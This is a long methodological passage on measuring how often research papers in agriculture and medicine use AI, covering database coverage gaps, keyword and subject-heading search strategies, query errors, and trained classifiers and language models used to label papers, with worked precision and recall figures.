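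Language is a greater concern. Mongeon and colleagues cite an analysis in which English makes up 75% of OpenAlex and 95% of Web of Science. The analysis also found that OpenAlex wrongly labels roughly 7% of articles as English, mainly because its software detects language from the title and abstract. In the matched records, Web of Science listed 3,915 articles and reviews in Chinese, and OpenAlex listed 394. Anyone who selected Chinese articles by OpenAlex's label would miss about 90% of them. Semantic Scholar's program for assigning subjects works only on English papers, so a soybean paper written in Portuguese would not count towards agriculture.

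Comparisons between countries suffer most from missing affiliations. According to a study that Borrego and Urbano cite, more than 60% of OpenAlex records lack some or all of the information on authors' institutions. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* notes that this leaves Chinese institutions particularly under-represented. OpenAlex's references are also incomplete. For the same 16.8 million recent publications, it had 586 million references and Web of Science had 725 million, partly because OpenAlex drops references to works it doesn't hold. Anyone using OpenAlex citations to trace AI methods will miss those links.

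### Closed full text and late indexing

Studies that need the full text lose far more papers, because many are behind paywalls. In *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could check how papers used foundation models only when the text was open access.

The study left Agricultural and Food Sciences out of its main results, along with ten other fields, because at most about one in fifteen of the field's 2024 papers that cited a foundation model could be read. Medicine had enough readable papers, and its adoption rate was 1.5% by 2024. Agriculture's absence from the main table is therefore no evidence that agricultural researchers use these models less. A supplementary chart includes agriculture, but a few unusual papers could shift its line considerably.

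Some apparent gaps come from the way researchers download the data. Trišović and colleagues at first found that 62% of open-access papers lacked reference data, and built their own system to extract it. They later discovered that Semantic Scholar's download service sometimes returned incomplete results when they requested 200 or more papers at once.

Late indexing affects the most recent year, which forecasters usually care about most. When the team took its data in March 2025, Semantic Scholar had fewer papers for 2024 than for 2023 because many new papers had not yet been indexed. The researchers therefore mostly report shares instead of totals, and they calculate growth rates only up to 2023. Shares are safer, but they can still mislead if AI papers are indexed sooner than others, which is plausible because computer scientists post preprints while agronomists mostly wait for journal publication.

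### Where agriculture begins and ends

Castro-Torres and colleagues worked mainly from abstracts, so they do have results for agriculture. In plant science, more than 5% of the 2024 works that reported any research method used AI. In a category called "Agricultural and Biological Sciences", the share was below 1%. A reader could quote either as the figure for agriculture.

The gap is surprising because plant science is normally a branch of agricultural and biological science. But the study's list of 46 fields mixes broad fields with narrower ones, and agricultural and biological science probably holds what was left after the researchers separated out plant science and ecology. If so, the wheat-rust paper and similar work on crop images would count under plant science, while much research on soil, livestock and food would stay in the broad category. Veterinary science is among the health sciences,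 where most fields were between 3% and 4%. Work on farm machinery or satellite images of crops may count as engineering or earth science.

The overall share of AI papers in agricultural research depends on the size of each part of the field. If plant science, at 5%, made up 30% of the field and the share everywhere else were 1%, the overall share would be 2.2%. If plant science made up 60%, it would be 3.4%. Counting a single topic inside or outside agriculture could also change the result, because AI papers are concentrated in a few topics. In most fields, the five most common topics among AI papers cover a share of those papers about 20 percentage points higher than the share of other papers covered by their own top five.

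All these rates are probably too low, because they come from abstracts. The plant science figure is the most relevant one available for a forecast about crop monitoring, but it would be a poor guide to dairy farming or food processing.

### What one Scopus search can support

Many studies of AI in agriculture search one database for a list of words and describe the results. In a fairly careful example, Garcia Vazquez and colleagues searched Scopus on 3 December 2020 for documents whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained at least one of eight AI terms, such as "machine learning" or "AI", and at least one of three farming terms: "agriculture", "farming" or "agricultural development".

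They set aside papers dated 2021, which left 5,048 documents. They then removed 37 duplicates and 15 retracted papers, read the remaining titles and abstracts, and rejected 1,164 documents as irrelevant. That left 3,832, so the search had a precision of about 77%. Some of the irrelevant papers were probably about cattle breeding, where "AI" usually stands for artificial insemination. Studies that don't check titles and abstracts would keep such papers.

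Nobody measured what share of the relevant papers the search found. Its terms did not include "neural network", "deep learning", "crop" or "wheat", so an abstract about a neural network that finds rust on wheat leaves could have matched neither the AI terms nor the agriculture terms. The researchers considered their list of terms broad because an earlier study had used only "artificial intelligence" and "agriculture".

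A Scopus search four weeks before the end of 2020 found 889 papers from 2019 and 918 from 2020. Scopus would have added more 2020 papers later, so the small increase doesn't show that growth had almost stopped. The study also gives no total for agricultural papers in Scopus, so its counts cannot separate the spread of AI from the growth of agricultural research or of the database.

China ranks first with 679 papers, followed by the United States with 581 and India with 565. Scopus covers only about a fifth of India's agricultural journals, so India's true position could be higher. Nearly 97% of the documents are in English, which probably reflects Scopus's coverage more than the languages agronomists write in.

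The study shows that Scopus held at least 3,800 documents on AI and farming by the end of 2020. Of the ten most frequent outlets, only *Computers and Electronics in Agriculture* is an agricultural journal. The others cover computing, remote sensing, optics, sensors and the environment, so an analyst who searched only agricultural journals would miss much of the research.

The search can't show how many agricultural researchers use AI. The screening kept papers that engaged with AI, whether or not they used it, and the most cited of them is a review of big data in farming. To estimate adoption from the same search, an analyst would have to pick out the papers that used AI on data, check a sample of the agricultural papers that the search missed, and divide each year's count by the total number of agricultural papers in Scopus for that year.

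## Finding AI papers by keywords and subject headings

Garcia Vazquez and colleagues searched Scopus for eight AI terms, and nobody knows how many papers on neural networks or deep learning they missed. An analyst can avoid such gaps by taking terms from publications that are certainly about AI and testing each term before using it. Bibliometric researchers call the resulting set of terms and rules a search strategy.

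### Building a list of terms

Baruffaldi and colleagues built a list of AI keywords for the OECD in the working paper *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence* (2020). Schmallenbach, Bärnighausen and Lerchenmueller reused the list in *The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research* (2024) and describe how Baruffaldi's team made it. The team started with articles from journals and conference proceedings listed under AI in a standard subject classification. They collected the articles' keywords and analysed which ones occurred together in titles and abstracts. They kept only keywords that appeared at least 100 times and ranked in the top 60% for relevance. AI experts from universities and industry then approved the list, which has 214 terms.

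The threshold of 100 removes new phrases as well as rare ones. "Large language model" would probably have fallen below it in 2020, so a list like this needs regular updates.

In *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021) describe a similar strategy for Web of Science in enough detail for others to repeat it. In February 2020 they searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "artificial intelligence" and found 24,807 records. Many described applications in particular industries, so they kept only the 9,422 in eight computing and robotics categories, then removed 818 applied papers by hand, leaving 8,604. They added 32,640 records from 19 specialist journals but excluded journals on applications, such as *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*.

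These records included both keywords that authors choose and Keywords Plus, which Web of Science generates from the works a paper cites. After dropping rare keywords and vague ones such as "system", the researchers had 214 candidates, by coincidence the same number as on the OECD list. Nine of them, including "machine learning", "neural net" and "expert system", appeared especially often alongside "artificial intelligence". These nine and "artificial intelligence" itself became the core query.

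The researchers then calculated a hit ratio for each of the other 204 candidates:

Hit ratio = records found by both the candidate and the core query / all records found by the candidate

They accepted a candidate if its ratio was at least 70% and rejected it if the ratio was 30% or less. If the ratio was in between, they read 25 abstracts that the candidate found and the core query did not, and accepted the candidate if more than half were relevant to AI. The table shows the results for some of the candidates.

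| Candidate | Records found | Hit ratio | Relevant abstracts out of 25 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long short-term memory (a neural network for sequences) | 2,316 | 91.2% | Not checked | Accepted |
| Random forest (a combination of many decision trees) | 14,190 | 46.5% | 23 | Accepted |
| Feature extraction | 18,493 | 34.4% | 12 | Rejected |
| Computer vision | 11,386 | 28.7% | Not checked | Rejected |
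| Big data | 16,201 | 18.7% | Not checked | Rejected |
| "AI" | 17,949 | 17.4% | Not checked | Rejected |
| Artificial bee colony | 2,569 | 14.7% | Not checked | Rejected |
| Logistic regression | 177,869 | 2.0% | Not checked | Rejected |

The hit ratio works well for "AI", an abbreviation for which Liu and colleagues found 164 meanings, 50 of them in science and medicine, including avian influenza, active ingredient and aridity index. But the ratio measures whether papers share vocabulary with the core query, not whether they are about AI. "Computer vision" fell just below the cutoff, so nobody read a sample of the papers containing it, although arXiv's computer vision category is normally counted as AI. A wheat-rust paper whose abstract has no AI term except "computer vision" would be missed unless it appeared in an AI journal.

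The samples of 25 are also small. If exactly half of a candidate term's additional papers are relevant, the term has an even chance of being accepted. "Feature extraction" failed with 12 relevant abstracts. One more would have added the 12,125 records that the term found and the core query missed, except any that other accepted terms had already found.

The researchers accepted 28 candidate terms on their hit ratio alone and 61 after reading abstracts. The core query brought the total to 99 terms, some with several spellings. The researchers also included everything in the journals that Web of Science classes as AI.

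### Four searches of the same articles

Liu and colleagues compared their search strategy with three others on Web of Science articles from January 2010 to May 2020. Searching only for "artificial intelligence", as Gao and colleagues had done, returned 13,310 articles. A list of terms that Zhou and colleagues developed from a title search returned 57,993. Liu and colleagues' own strategy returned 337,174. A list from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, returned 532,314, forty times as many as "artificial intelligence" alone.

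A longer list can miss articles that a shorter one finds. The list by Zhou and colleagues missed more than two-thirds of the articles that the single phrase found. WIPO's set was 58% larger than the new strategy's but lacked 28% of that strategy's articles. (The paper gives 37% instead of 58%, but that is how much smaller the new strategy's set was.)

Three terms that only WIPO used account for much of the difference between the two largest sets: "logistic regression", "hidden Markov model" (a statistical model of sequences) and "fuzzy logic" (reasoning with degrees of truth). Searching for these terms returned 195,477 articles, of which the new strategy found only 5,334. If WIPO's search returned them all, the rest make up about two-thirds of the articles that it alone found. The largest groups were in public health and medicine, where a manual check found very few papers related to AI.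 In medicine, then, whether to include "logistic regression" can affect the results more than the rest of the search terms.

The comparison covers size and overlap. Liu and colleagues argue that their strategy balances precision and recall, but measuring recall would require a set of articles in which people had already identified the AI papers.

### Medical Subject Headings

PubMed users can search for articles by subject heading as well as by the authors' wording. The US National Library of Medicine gives each article in Medline, the largest part of PubMed, several terms from a fixed vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). Specialists at the library used to read the articles and choose the headings. Since 2022 software has chosen them for most articles, and people check some of the results. The headings for an article's main subjects are marked, so users can limit a search to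 those.

A search by subject heading can find a paper whatever its authors call their method. It can also distinguish papers about neural networks in computers from papers about those in a mouse's brain, which a search for the words "neural network" can't do.

MeSH arranges its headings in a tree, and a PubMed search for one heading normally includes all those below it. *A Bibliographic Dataset of Health Artificial Intelligence Research* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2024) lists the branch for AI. Directly below "Artificial Intelligence" are computer heuristics, expert systems, fuzzy logic, knowledge bases, machine learning, natural language processing, computer neural networks and robotics. Knowledge bases include Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. A search for AI could therefore return a genetics paper that only looks up genes in that vocabulary, or a paper on a robot that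 a surgeon steers by hand.

Articles outside Medline may have no headings. Shi and colleagues combined Medline with Dimensions, and 23,108 of their 75,820 publications (30%) lacked MeSH terms. They filled the gap with the library's Medical Text Indexer, a program that suggests headings based on the title and abstract. Like keyword searches, these headings therefore miss methods that appear only in the full text.

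### Medical searches that count too much

Shi and colleagues accepted a Medline article if it had one heading for a disease, a mental disorder or health care and another for AI. The AI headings were "Artificial Intelligence", "Big Data" and "Medical Records Systems, Computerized", along with all the narrower headings under them. Under the last of these, a survey of what nurses think of a new electronic records system would qualify even if the system contains no AI. "Big Data" is doubtful too, since fewer than a fifth of the Web of Science articles that mention it also matched the core query of Liu and colleagues. The articles from Dimensions came from a category that combines AI with image processing, so they could include articles about ordinary software for sharpening X-rays.

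Users of the dataset can largely correct this by keeping only publications that Shi and colleagues labelled with one of five types of AI technology, which range from decision rules to robotics. None of the five covers records systems or big data, so the resulting set is much stricter.

For *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (2022), Celi, Cellini and colleagues searched PubMed for clinical AI articles from 2019. They combined title words with several headings, including "Algorithms". "Artificial Intelligence" is a branch of "Algorithms" in the MeSH tree, so this heading brought in all of AI along with much else. Doctors also use "algorithm" for a fixed series of steps, such as a flow chart for treating cardiac arrest.

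The search returned 30,576 articles. Two reviewers screened a random 2,000 and accepted 368, or 18.4%, which implies that the full results contained about 5,600 articles of the kind the researchers wanted. The 18.4% understates the search's precision for AI, because the reviewers also rejected AI papers that were not original clinical research on humans, written in English.

A broad search does little harm if good screening follows. Celi and colleagues trained a program on the screened articles and ran it on the others, but the resulting total of 7,314 was about 30% higher than expected from the reviewers' sample. Sampling chance could explain a difference of about 9%. The researchers had told the program to accept borderline cases to avoid losing relevant articles, which may explain part of the rest.

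### A query without inner brackets

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A bibliometric analysis of the advance of artificial intelligence in medicine*, searched Web of Science for English-language articles from 2019 to 2023. They give their title query as:

TI = ("artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning" OR "deep learning" AND "medicine")

Web of Science applies AND before OR unless brackets indicate another order. It therefore reads the query as:

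TI = ("artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning" OR ("deep learning" AND "medicine"))

An article qualifies if its title contains "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", whatever the field. Only "deep learning" has to appear together with "medicine". The researchers probably meant to require "medicine" in every case:

TI = (("artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning" OR "deep learning") AND "medicine")

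The table applies both versions to three invented titles and one real one.

| Title | Query as published | Query with inner brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for detecting wheat rust | Found | Not found |
| Deep learning for bleeding on brain scans | Not found | Not found |
| Deep learning in emergency medicine | Found | Found |
| *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* | Found | Not found |

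The study reports 1,811 articles, which fits neither version of the query. The published version should return far more because it covers every field of research. The version with the inner brackets could not have found the real article in the table, yet Lin and colleagues rank that article first for citations from other articles in their set. They may have searched a different part of the record or screened the results in a way that the query doesn't show.

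Lin and colleagues' search found only a small part of the literature. They report 144 articles for 2019 and infer that researchers' understanding was then at a "nascent stage". Judging by the sample that Celi and colleagues screened, PubMed had about 5,600 clinical AI articles for the same year, nearly forty times as many. The two studies used different databases, but that explains at most a small part of the gap.

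Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine*, searched Web of Science titles for the same three AI phrases. They restricted the results to medicine by using 73 of the database's medical subject categories rather than requiring the word "medicine". They accepted "AI" in a title only if "artificial intelligence" appeared in the title, abstract or keywords, which excludes most papers on artificial insemination. They found 29,192 articles, about sixteen times as many as Lin and colleagues, though not for exactly the same years.

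This careful search probably has high precision, but its recall must be modest because it misses articles whose titles mention only a neural network or a random forest, as well as hospital studies published in computing journals.

### Adding conference papers to PubMed

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and PubMed covers few of these, so Schmallenbach and colleagues searched OpenAlex as well. In PubMed they looked for the 214 OECD terms in titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2022 and found 388,633 articles. They then searched 2.4 million conference papers in OpenAlex for the same terms. To select those on the life sciences, they kept the 28,848 papers that OpenAlex had tagged with biology, chemistry, medicine or psychology.

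The final dataset has 397,967 publications, after the researchers removed those they apparently could not assign to a country. This removed 19% of the conference papers but less than 4% of the PubMed articles. Conference papers make up only 6% of the final total, so the overall growth of 20% a year since 2010 mostly reflects PubMed articles.

Two reviewers checked 150 publications from each source. They judged that 90% of the PubMed articles applied AI in some way and that 93% of the conference papers concerned the life sciences. They did not check whether the conference papers applied AI, so the precision of the conference set is unknown.

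Schmallenbach and colleagues tested recall on 15 special issues on AI that life science journals published in 2022, and their dataset contained 92% of the articles. Recall for ordinary papers is probably lower, because authors who write for a special issue on AI have good reason to mention AI in the title or abstract. Such a test would not include a radiology paper that mentions its neural network only in the methods section.

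The researchers also tried the search strategy of Liu and colleagues, which was slightly more precise than the OECD list but found fewer than half as many articles. Both lists come from a systematic procedure, so two analysts could each choose one in good faith and report counts of AI papers that differ by a factor of two.

### Automatic topic tags

OpenAlex uses software to tag papers by subject, so analysts don't have to choose search terms. The older of its two tagging systems, called concepts, has about 65,000 subjects taken from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. A program assigns concepts to each paper based on its title and abstract, and scores how well each concept fits. A paper that gets a narrow concept also gets all the broader ones above it.

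In the newer system, called topics, software groups papers that are closely connected through citations, and a language model names each group based on the titles and abstracts of its 100 most representative papers. Each topic belongs to a subfield, such as artificial intelligence or public administration. An analyst who counts only papers whose main topic is in the AI subfield could miss the wheat-rust paper, because OpenAlex has placed it in plant science.

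The rule that counts only papers tagged with "AI" or "machine learning" comes from the OECD's AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) and uses the older tags. It is separate from the OECD's list of 214 terms, so two totals attributed to the OECD can differ.

The tags also change. The OECD first applied the rule to Microsoft Academic Graph, OpenAlex's predecessor, whose subject list changed every six months. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* uses OECD.AI figures downloaded in late 2025 and early 2026, and warns that the values for a given year can differ between the two downloads. A forecaster who compares this year's download with last year's could mistake such a revision for growth, so taking the whole series from one download is safer.

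### The same terms in five kinds of metadata

Cheng and Schintler (2026), in *When AI Classifies*, tested how much search results depend on which part of the record an analyst searches. They searched five kinds of metadata for the same AI terms, using English-language publications on public administration, 152,697 from Web of Science and 246,246 from OpenAlex. The terms were broad, such as "machine learning" and "generative AI", and did not include individual techniques such as neural networks. For OpenAlex's concepts and keywords, which are both assigned by software, they required a relevance score of at least 0.2.

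The researchers used DOIs to find out which publications the searches had in common.

| Where the terms had to appear | Records | Records with a DOI | Shared with Web of Science text | Shared with OpenAlex concepts | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science text (titles, abstracts, authors' keywords) | 959 | 923 | – | 2 | 2024 |
| Web of Science Keywords Plus | 133 | 125 | 79 | 0 | 2024 |
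| OpenAlex titles and abstracts | 204 | 189 | 8 | 34 | 2023 |
| OpenAlex concepts | 494 | 282 | 2 | – | 2011 |
| OpenAlex keywords | 387 | 235 | 2 | 235 | 2012 |

The databases barely overlap, partly because they define public administration differently. Web of Science selects whole journals, while OpenAlex assigns each publication to a field separately. OpenAlex's AI papers in "public administration" include some from a leading computer vision journal, which suggests that OpenAlex misclassified them. Many OpenAlex records also lack a DOI, so the true overlap may be somewhat larger.

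The comparison within OpenAlex is fairer, because all three searches covered the same 246,246 publications. Even so, only 34 publications were found by both the search of titles and abstracts and the search of concepts. Missing abstracts probably explain some of the difference, since the program that assigns concepts can work from a title alone. Cheng and Schintler did not check which publications were really about AI, so their results don't show which search was best.

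The choice also affects the apparent history of AI in the field. AI papers accumulate steadily from 1980 in the OpenAlex concepts, but in the Web of Science text they are rare until a steep rise beginning around 2023. The two curves would lead to very different forecasts, so a forecaster should read a sample of the papers behind a curve before relying on it.

### Keywords against full text

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* provides one of the largest tests of a keyword search. The researchers gathered 364 terms from earlier studies and removed the vaguest, which left 203. Some of these are still broad, such as "image processing", "virtual reality" and "unmanned aerial vehicle". In Scopus, the list matched 5.2 million titles, abstracts and author keywords from 2000 onwards.

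For the test, the researchers obtained the full text of 121,533 papers that acknowledge the use of a supercomputer. They used a language model, Gemma 2, to classify each paper by whether it was related to AI "in any way", including by discussing it. The test therefore concerns engagement with AI, not adoption. The table compares the model's labels with those from the keyword search.

| | Model: AI | Model: not AI | Total |
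|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords: AI | 8,692 | 2,254 | 10,946 |
| Keywords: not AI | 5,312 | 105,275 | 110,587 |
| Total | 14,004 | 107,529 | 121,533 |

If the model's labels are correct, the search's precision and recall follow directly:

Precision = 8,692 / (8,692 + 2,254) = 79.4%

Recall = 8,692 / (8,692 + 5,312) = 62.1%

The F1 score is 0.70 and specificity is 97.9%. Kappa works out at 0.66, which the study rounds to 0.7.

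The search missed more than a third of the AI papers, but its total was only 22% too low (10,946 instead of 14,004) because 2,254 false positives partly offset the 5,312 misses. A keyword count can therefore come fairly close to the right number while including many of the wrong papers. This doesn't matter if only the total is needed, but it is a problem for a study of what the AI papers are about.

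Different search terms would probably still miss many of these papers, because the search covered only the title, abstract and author keywords, while the model used the full text. Some authors also describe AI methods in the language of their own field, which a general list of AI terms is unlikely to include.

The reference labels also come from a model, and the researchers report checking only a sample of the papers it labelled AI. They read 200 and found explicit evidence of AI in 195. If even 2% of the 105,275 papers that both methods classed as non-AI were really about AI, the recall of the keyword search would fall from 62% to 54%. But some of the 2,254 false positives may be AI papers that the model missed, in which case the search's precision is higher than measured.

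Gemma 2 and the study's second model, Gemma 3, agreed on 93.6% of the papers, but most of the papers had nothing to do with AI, which inflates that figure. If the 31 papers in the comparison of development and use were all the papers that both models labelled AI, the F1 score between the models was about 0.66, slightly lower than the score between the keywords and Gemma 2. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the keyword search's apparent errors reflect uncertainty about what counts as related to AI.

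Papers that acknowledge a supercomputer are also unusual. About 12% of them involved AI, according to the model, and precision falls where AI is rarer. In a field where 1% of papers involve AI, a search with the same recall and specificity would have a precision of only 23%, and its raw count would be 2.7 times the true number. An analyst would have to correct the share for these errors before using it.

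## Finding AI papers with trained classifiers and language models

A keyword search finds the wheat-rust paper only if its record contains a term on the list. Researchers can instead train a text classifier on thousands of titles and abstracts already labelled as AI or non-AI, so that it learns which wording goes with each label. The classifier can then identify AI papers that use none of the obvious terms, but it may misclassify papers written differently from its examples, which is a serious problem for papers in medicine and agriculture.

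### How a classifier learns the label

Most of the classifiers described here start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 after training it to fill in missing words. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then adjusts the numbers in twelve rounds based on the surrounding tokens, so "network" ends up with different numbers in "neural network" and "a network of farms".

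To make a classifier, researchers add a final layer that combines these numbers into two scores, a for AI and b for non-AI. A standard formula turns the scores into a probability:

P(AI) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If a is 2 and b is 0, the probability is 0.88, and with a cutoff of 0.5 the paper gets the AI label. During training, a program compares each probability with the correct label and slightly adjusts the model's weights to bring the two closer. Training an existing model further in this way is called fine-tuning.

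Researchers hold back some of the labelled papers and use them to measure precision and recall. The results may not hold for papers unlike those in the test.

### Learning from arXiv's tags

Dunham and colleagues took their labels from arXiv, where authors had tagged more than a million papers from 2010 to 2019. They treated papers with any of the six AI tags as positive examples and all others as negative. They used 80% of the papers for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Their model was SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers. They left its weights fixed and trained only the part that turns its output into a label.

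On the test papers, the classifer had a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt a method from the publisher Elsevier, whose staff had cut 800,000 candidate keywords to 797. Outside experts could not agree on a list, so Elsevier's own experts scored the terms. A program then learned how much weight to give each group of terms. Even when trained on arXiv's tags, this method found only 49% of the AI papers.

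The final version of the study by Dunham and colleagues applies the approach to three larger databases: Web of Science, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph. It reports F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.86 for separate classifiers for language processing, computer vision and robotics. In the first version, a classifier for machine learning alone scored only 0.59 because it missed more than half of the papers tagged as machine learning.

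All these scores come from arXiv papers. The researchers had no labelled papers from Web of Science, so they checked whether the results there looked plausible. The robotics classifier accepted 91% of papers in the robotics category and almost none in microbiology, as expected. But the classifier for multiagent systems (groups of interacting programs or robots) accepted 39% of papers in information and library science. It was trained on only about 2,600 positive examples and had probably learned to match general words about people and organisations.

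Dunham and colleagues also left out Web of Science categories that had little in common with arXiv. They kept plant sciences and neuroscience but not agriculture, general medicine or radiology. The hospital's brain-scan paper would therefore never have reached the classifier if its journal was listed only under radiology. The wheat-rust paper would have reached it only if Web of Science also listed the agronomy journal under a category such as plant sciences. They said they wanted to fill the gaps in agriculture and medicine, and suggested using citations as well as text.

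### Georgetown's later classifiers and the OpenAlex overlay

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Dunham and colleagues worked, has since updated the classifier. The newer version uses SPECTER, a model trained partly on citation links so that papers connected by citations get similar numerical representations. Schoeberl and colleagues report a precision of 89% and a recall of 87% on arXiv papers.

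The gain in precision is smaller than it looks, because the new classifier's test had a larger share of AI papers, which alone raises precision. The old and new classifiers both wrongly accepted about 2% of the non-AI papers in their tests. But AI papers made up about 10% of the old classifier's test and about 16% of the new one's, judging by the counts that Toney-Wails and colleagues give for a classifier with the same scores.

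Schoeberl and colleagues compared the new classifier with three other methods. The first searched for 104 English and 35 Chinese terms. The second used subject labels from Microsoft Academic Graph. The third used clusters of papers that cite one another, and counted a whole cluster as AI if most of its papers appeared to be. They ran all four methods on papers from leading AI conferences, where nearly all papers should count as AI.

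| Method | Share of AI conference papers found |
|---|---|
| arXiv-trained classifier | 81% |
| Citation clusters | 76% |
| Keyword search | 50% |
| Microsoft subject labels | 44% |

The test favours the classifier, because many of the conference papers were also on arXiv and so were among its training examples. It is also slightly unfair to all four methods, because AI conferences accept some papers that are not about AI. For example, one paper counted as a miss for the classifier is a study of sales on an anonymous online marketplace.

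Together, the four methods selected about five million of the 72.6 million publications in Georgetown's collection, but only 595,000 were selected by all four. The keyword search and the classifier returned similar totals, 2.5 million and 2.7 million. Only about half of the papers in each set were also in the other, so similar totals are weak evidence that two methods select the same papers.

ETO, part of the same Georgetown centre, now publishes such labels for OpenAlex in a free add-on, called an overlay, that it updates monthly. According to the overlay's *Documentation*, each work has an AI field that is true, false or blank. Blank means the classifier did not run, usually because the work has no English title or abstract.

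Anyone calculating AI's share should leave the blanks out of the denominator. If 400 of 1,000 soybean papers are in Portuguese and 30 of the 600 in English use AI, the share is 5% of the classified papers. Treating the blanks as "false" would reduce it to 3%. The share among the Portuguese papers may differ from 5%.

Some labels are also based on very little text. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the merged collection behind its tools, 68% of articles have an English title and 41% have an English abstract. At least 27% therefore have an English title but no English abstract, and the classifier labels those from 2010 onwards using the title alone.

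### Training on labels from GPT

arXiv's tags supply plenty of AI papers, but the non-AI papers there are mostly physics, mathematics and other computing. A classifier trained on them gets little practice in rejecting papers about surgery or soil. Toney-Wails and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's chatbots label papers from all of science.

They first tested nine prompts on arXiv papers, telling the chatbot to act as a reader, a researcher or an expert in AI and to return a label with a probability. The role made little difference. With the plainest prompts, GPT-3.5 matched arXiv's tags for only 76% to 79% of papers. Labelling every paper non-AI would have scored about 84%, if the sample resembled the whole of arXiv. When the researchers added that some scientific papers are not about AI and told the chatbot to use the AI label only if confident, GPT-3.5's score rose to between 91% and 92%.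 GPT-4 scored at least 91% with every prompt but cost about twenty times as much.

GPT-4 correctly classified 99% of papers with arXiv's machine learning tag. The researchers suspect that its training data included these papers and their tags, which may partly explain its success. Its accuracy on veterinary papers could be quite different.

The researchers then drew about 76,000 papers from OpenAlex, had GPT label them, and trained a SPECTER classifier on 70% of them. GPT had labelled only 1,288 of the 53,459 training papers as AI papers. On other GPT-labelled papers, the classifier had a precision of 70% and a recall of 92%. Precision was low largely because AI papers were rare, making up 2.4% of the test papers. If GPT's labels were right, the classifier wrongly accepted only about 1% of the non-AI papers.

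The headline result comes from another test, on about 50,800 papers from 13 AI conferences. The GPT-trained classifier labelled 82% of them as AI, and the arXiv-trained one 73%. The study reports these figures as accuracy, but they measure recall, because every paper in the test was supposed to be AI and a program that labelled everything AI would have scored 100%.

Part of the nine-point gain seems to come from a broader definition of AI. The GPT-trained classifier accepted 38 percentage points more of the papers at a conference on information retrieval, the science behind search engines, than the older classifier did, and 24 points more at one on web technology. The older classifier learned from six arXiv categories, which do not include information retrieval. These two conferences supplied 7% of the papers but more than a quarter of the gain, which falls to about seven points without them.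 The choice of papers affects measured recall about as much as the choice of classifier does. Schoeberl and colleagues had found a recall of 81% for an arXiv-trained classifier on a larger set of conference papers.

### Training on AI journals and conferences

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in two stages to find AI papers in six natural sciences, including medicine and biology. They labeled the training papers by where they were published. The positive examples were the 26,165 papers that OpenAlex assigns to the six sciences and that had appeared in eight well-known AI journals and conferences. The negative examples were 291,035 papers drawn at random from the other papers in those sciences.

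They then ran the resulting classifier on all of OpenAlex and averaged its probabilities for each journal and conference. They added a venue to the list of AI venues if it had more than 100 papers and an average above 80%, or if its name included "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". This produced 31,311 positive examples, which they combined with 231,258 negative ones for another round of training.

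They trained one model on titles and another on abstracts, then averaged the two probabilities. If a radiology paper's title gives 0.3 because it mentions only bleeding and brain scans, and its abstract gives 0.8 because it describes a neural network, the average is 0.55, so the paper counts as AI at a cutoff of 0.5. The abstract model takes at most 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, so it doesn't process the end of many medical abstracts.

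This design needs no hand labelling for training, but it mislabels some papers. An AI paper in an ordinary agronomy or radiology journal counts as a negative example if the random draw includes it. Judging by how common AI papers turned out to be, about 1,600 of the 231,258 negative examples were probably AI papers of this kind. That is less than 1%, so the harm may be small, but researchers need to find these papers to track AI's spread.

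The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.875 on the 1,320 papers that experts had labelled. An F1 score alone cannot show whether a count is too high or too low. A score of about 0.875 could come from a precision of 80% and a recall of 97%, which would make the count 21% too high, or from a precision of 97% and a recall of 80%, which would make it 17% too low.

Hao and colleagues describe a case in which the classifier mislabelled a geoscience paper as AI after giving much weight to "deep" and "representing", which are common in AI papers because of deep learning and representation learning. The geoscientists had used "representing" in its everyday sense and "deep" to describe a degree of uncertainty. A keyword list that included "deep learning" but not "deep" could have avoided this mistake.

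### Extracting the method first

Castro-Torres and colleagues gave written instructions to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model that they could run on their own supercomputer, instead of training a classifier. The model first copied the sentences of an abstract that describe the study's methods. It then received only those sentences, listed the methods and marked whether any of them involved AI. The first step should remove introductory remarks, such as one that deep learning has transformed radiology, so that they don't affect the label.

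The researchers write that the second step classified each method separately, but in their published prompt they ask the model for a single yes or no for the whole abstract, plus a list of methods. For a paper that uses both logistic regression and a neural network, the answer would be "yes" followed by both names, with no indication of which of the two the model classified as AI.

They tried three versions of the second prompt:

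- The basic version gave no examples of methods.
- Another always gave the same eight AI methods and eight non-AI methods.
- The last drew eight of each at random for every abstract.

They expected the fixed examples to make the model identify too few AI papers and the random ones to make it identify too many. Under all three versions, AI adoption in the physical sciences and engineering began to grow steadily in the late 1980s, so this result does not depend on the examples. The main results use the basic version.

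The researchers scored the model twice on the 911 abstracts that people also coded, first against the labels the coders had agreed on and then against the final labels, which the model had influenced.

| Task and reference labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract report methods? Coders' labels | 90.5% | 99.1% | 0.946 |
| Does the abstract report methods? Final labels | 92.4% | 99.6% | 0.959 |
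| Are the methods AI? Coders' labels | 83.0% | 96.2% | 0.891 |
| Are the methods AI? Final labels | 85.8% | 97.9% | 0.914 |

The scores against the coders' own labels are the safer ones to quote.

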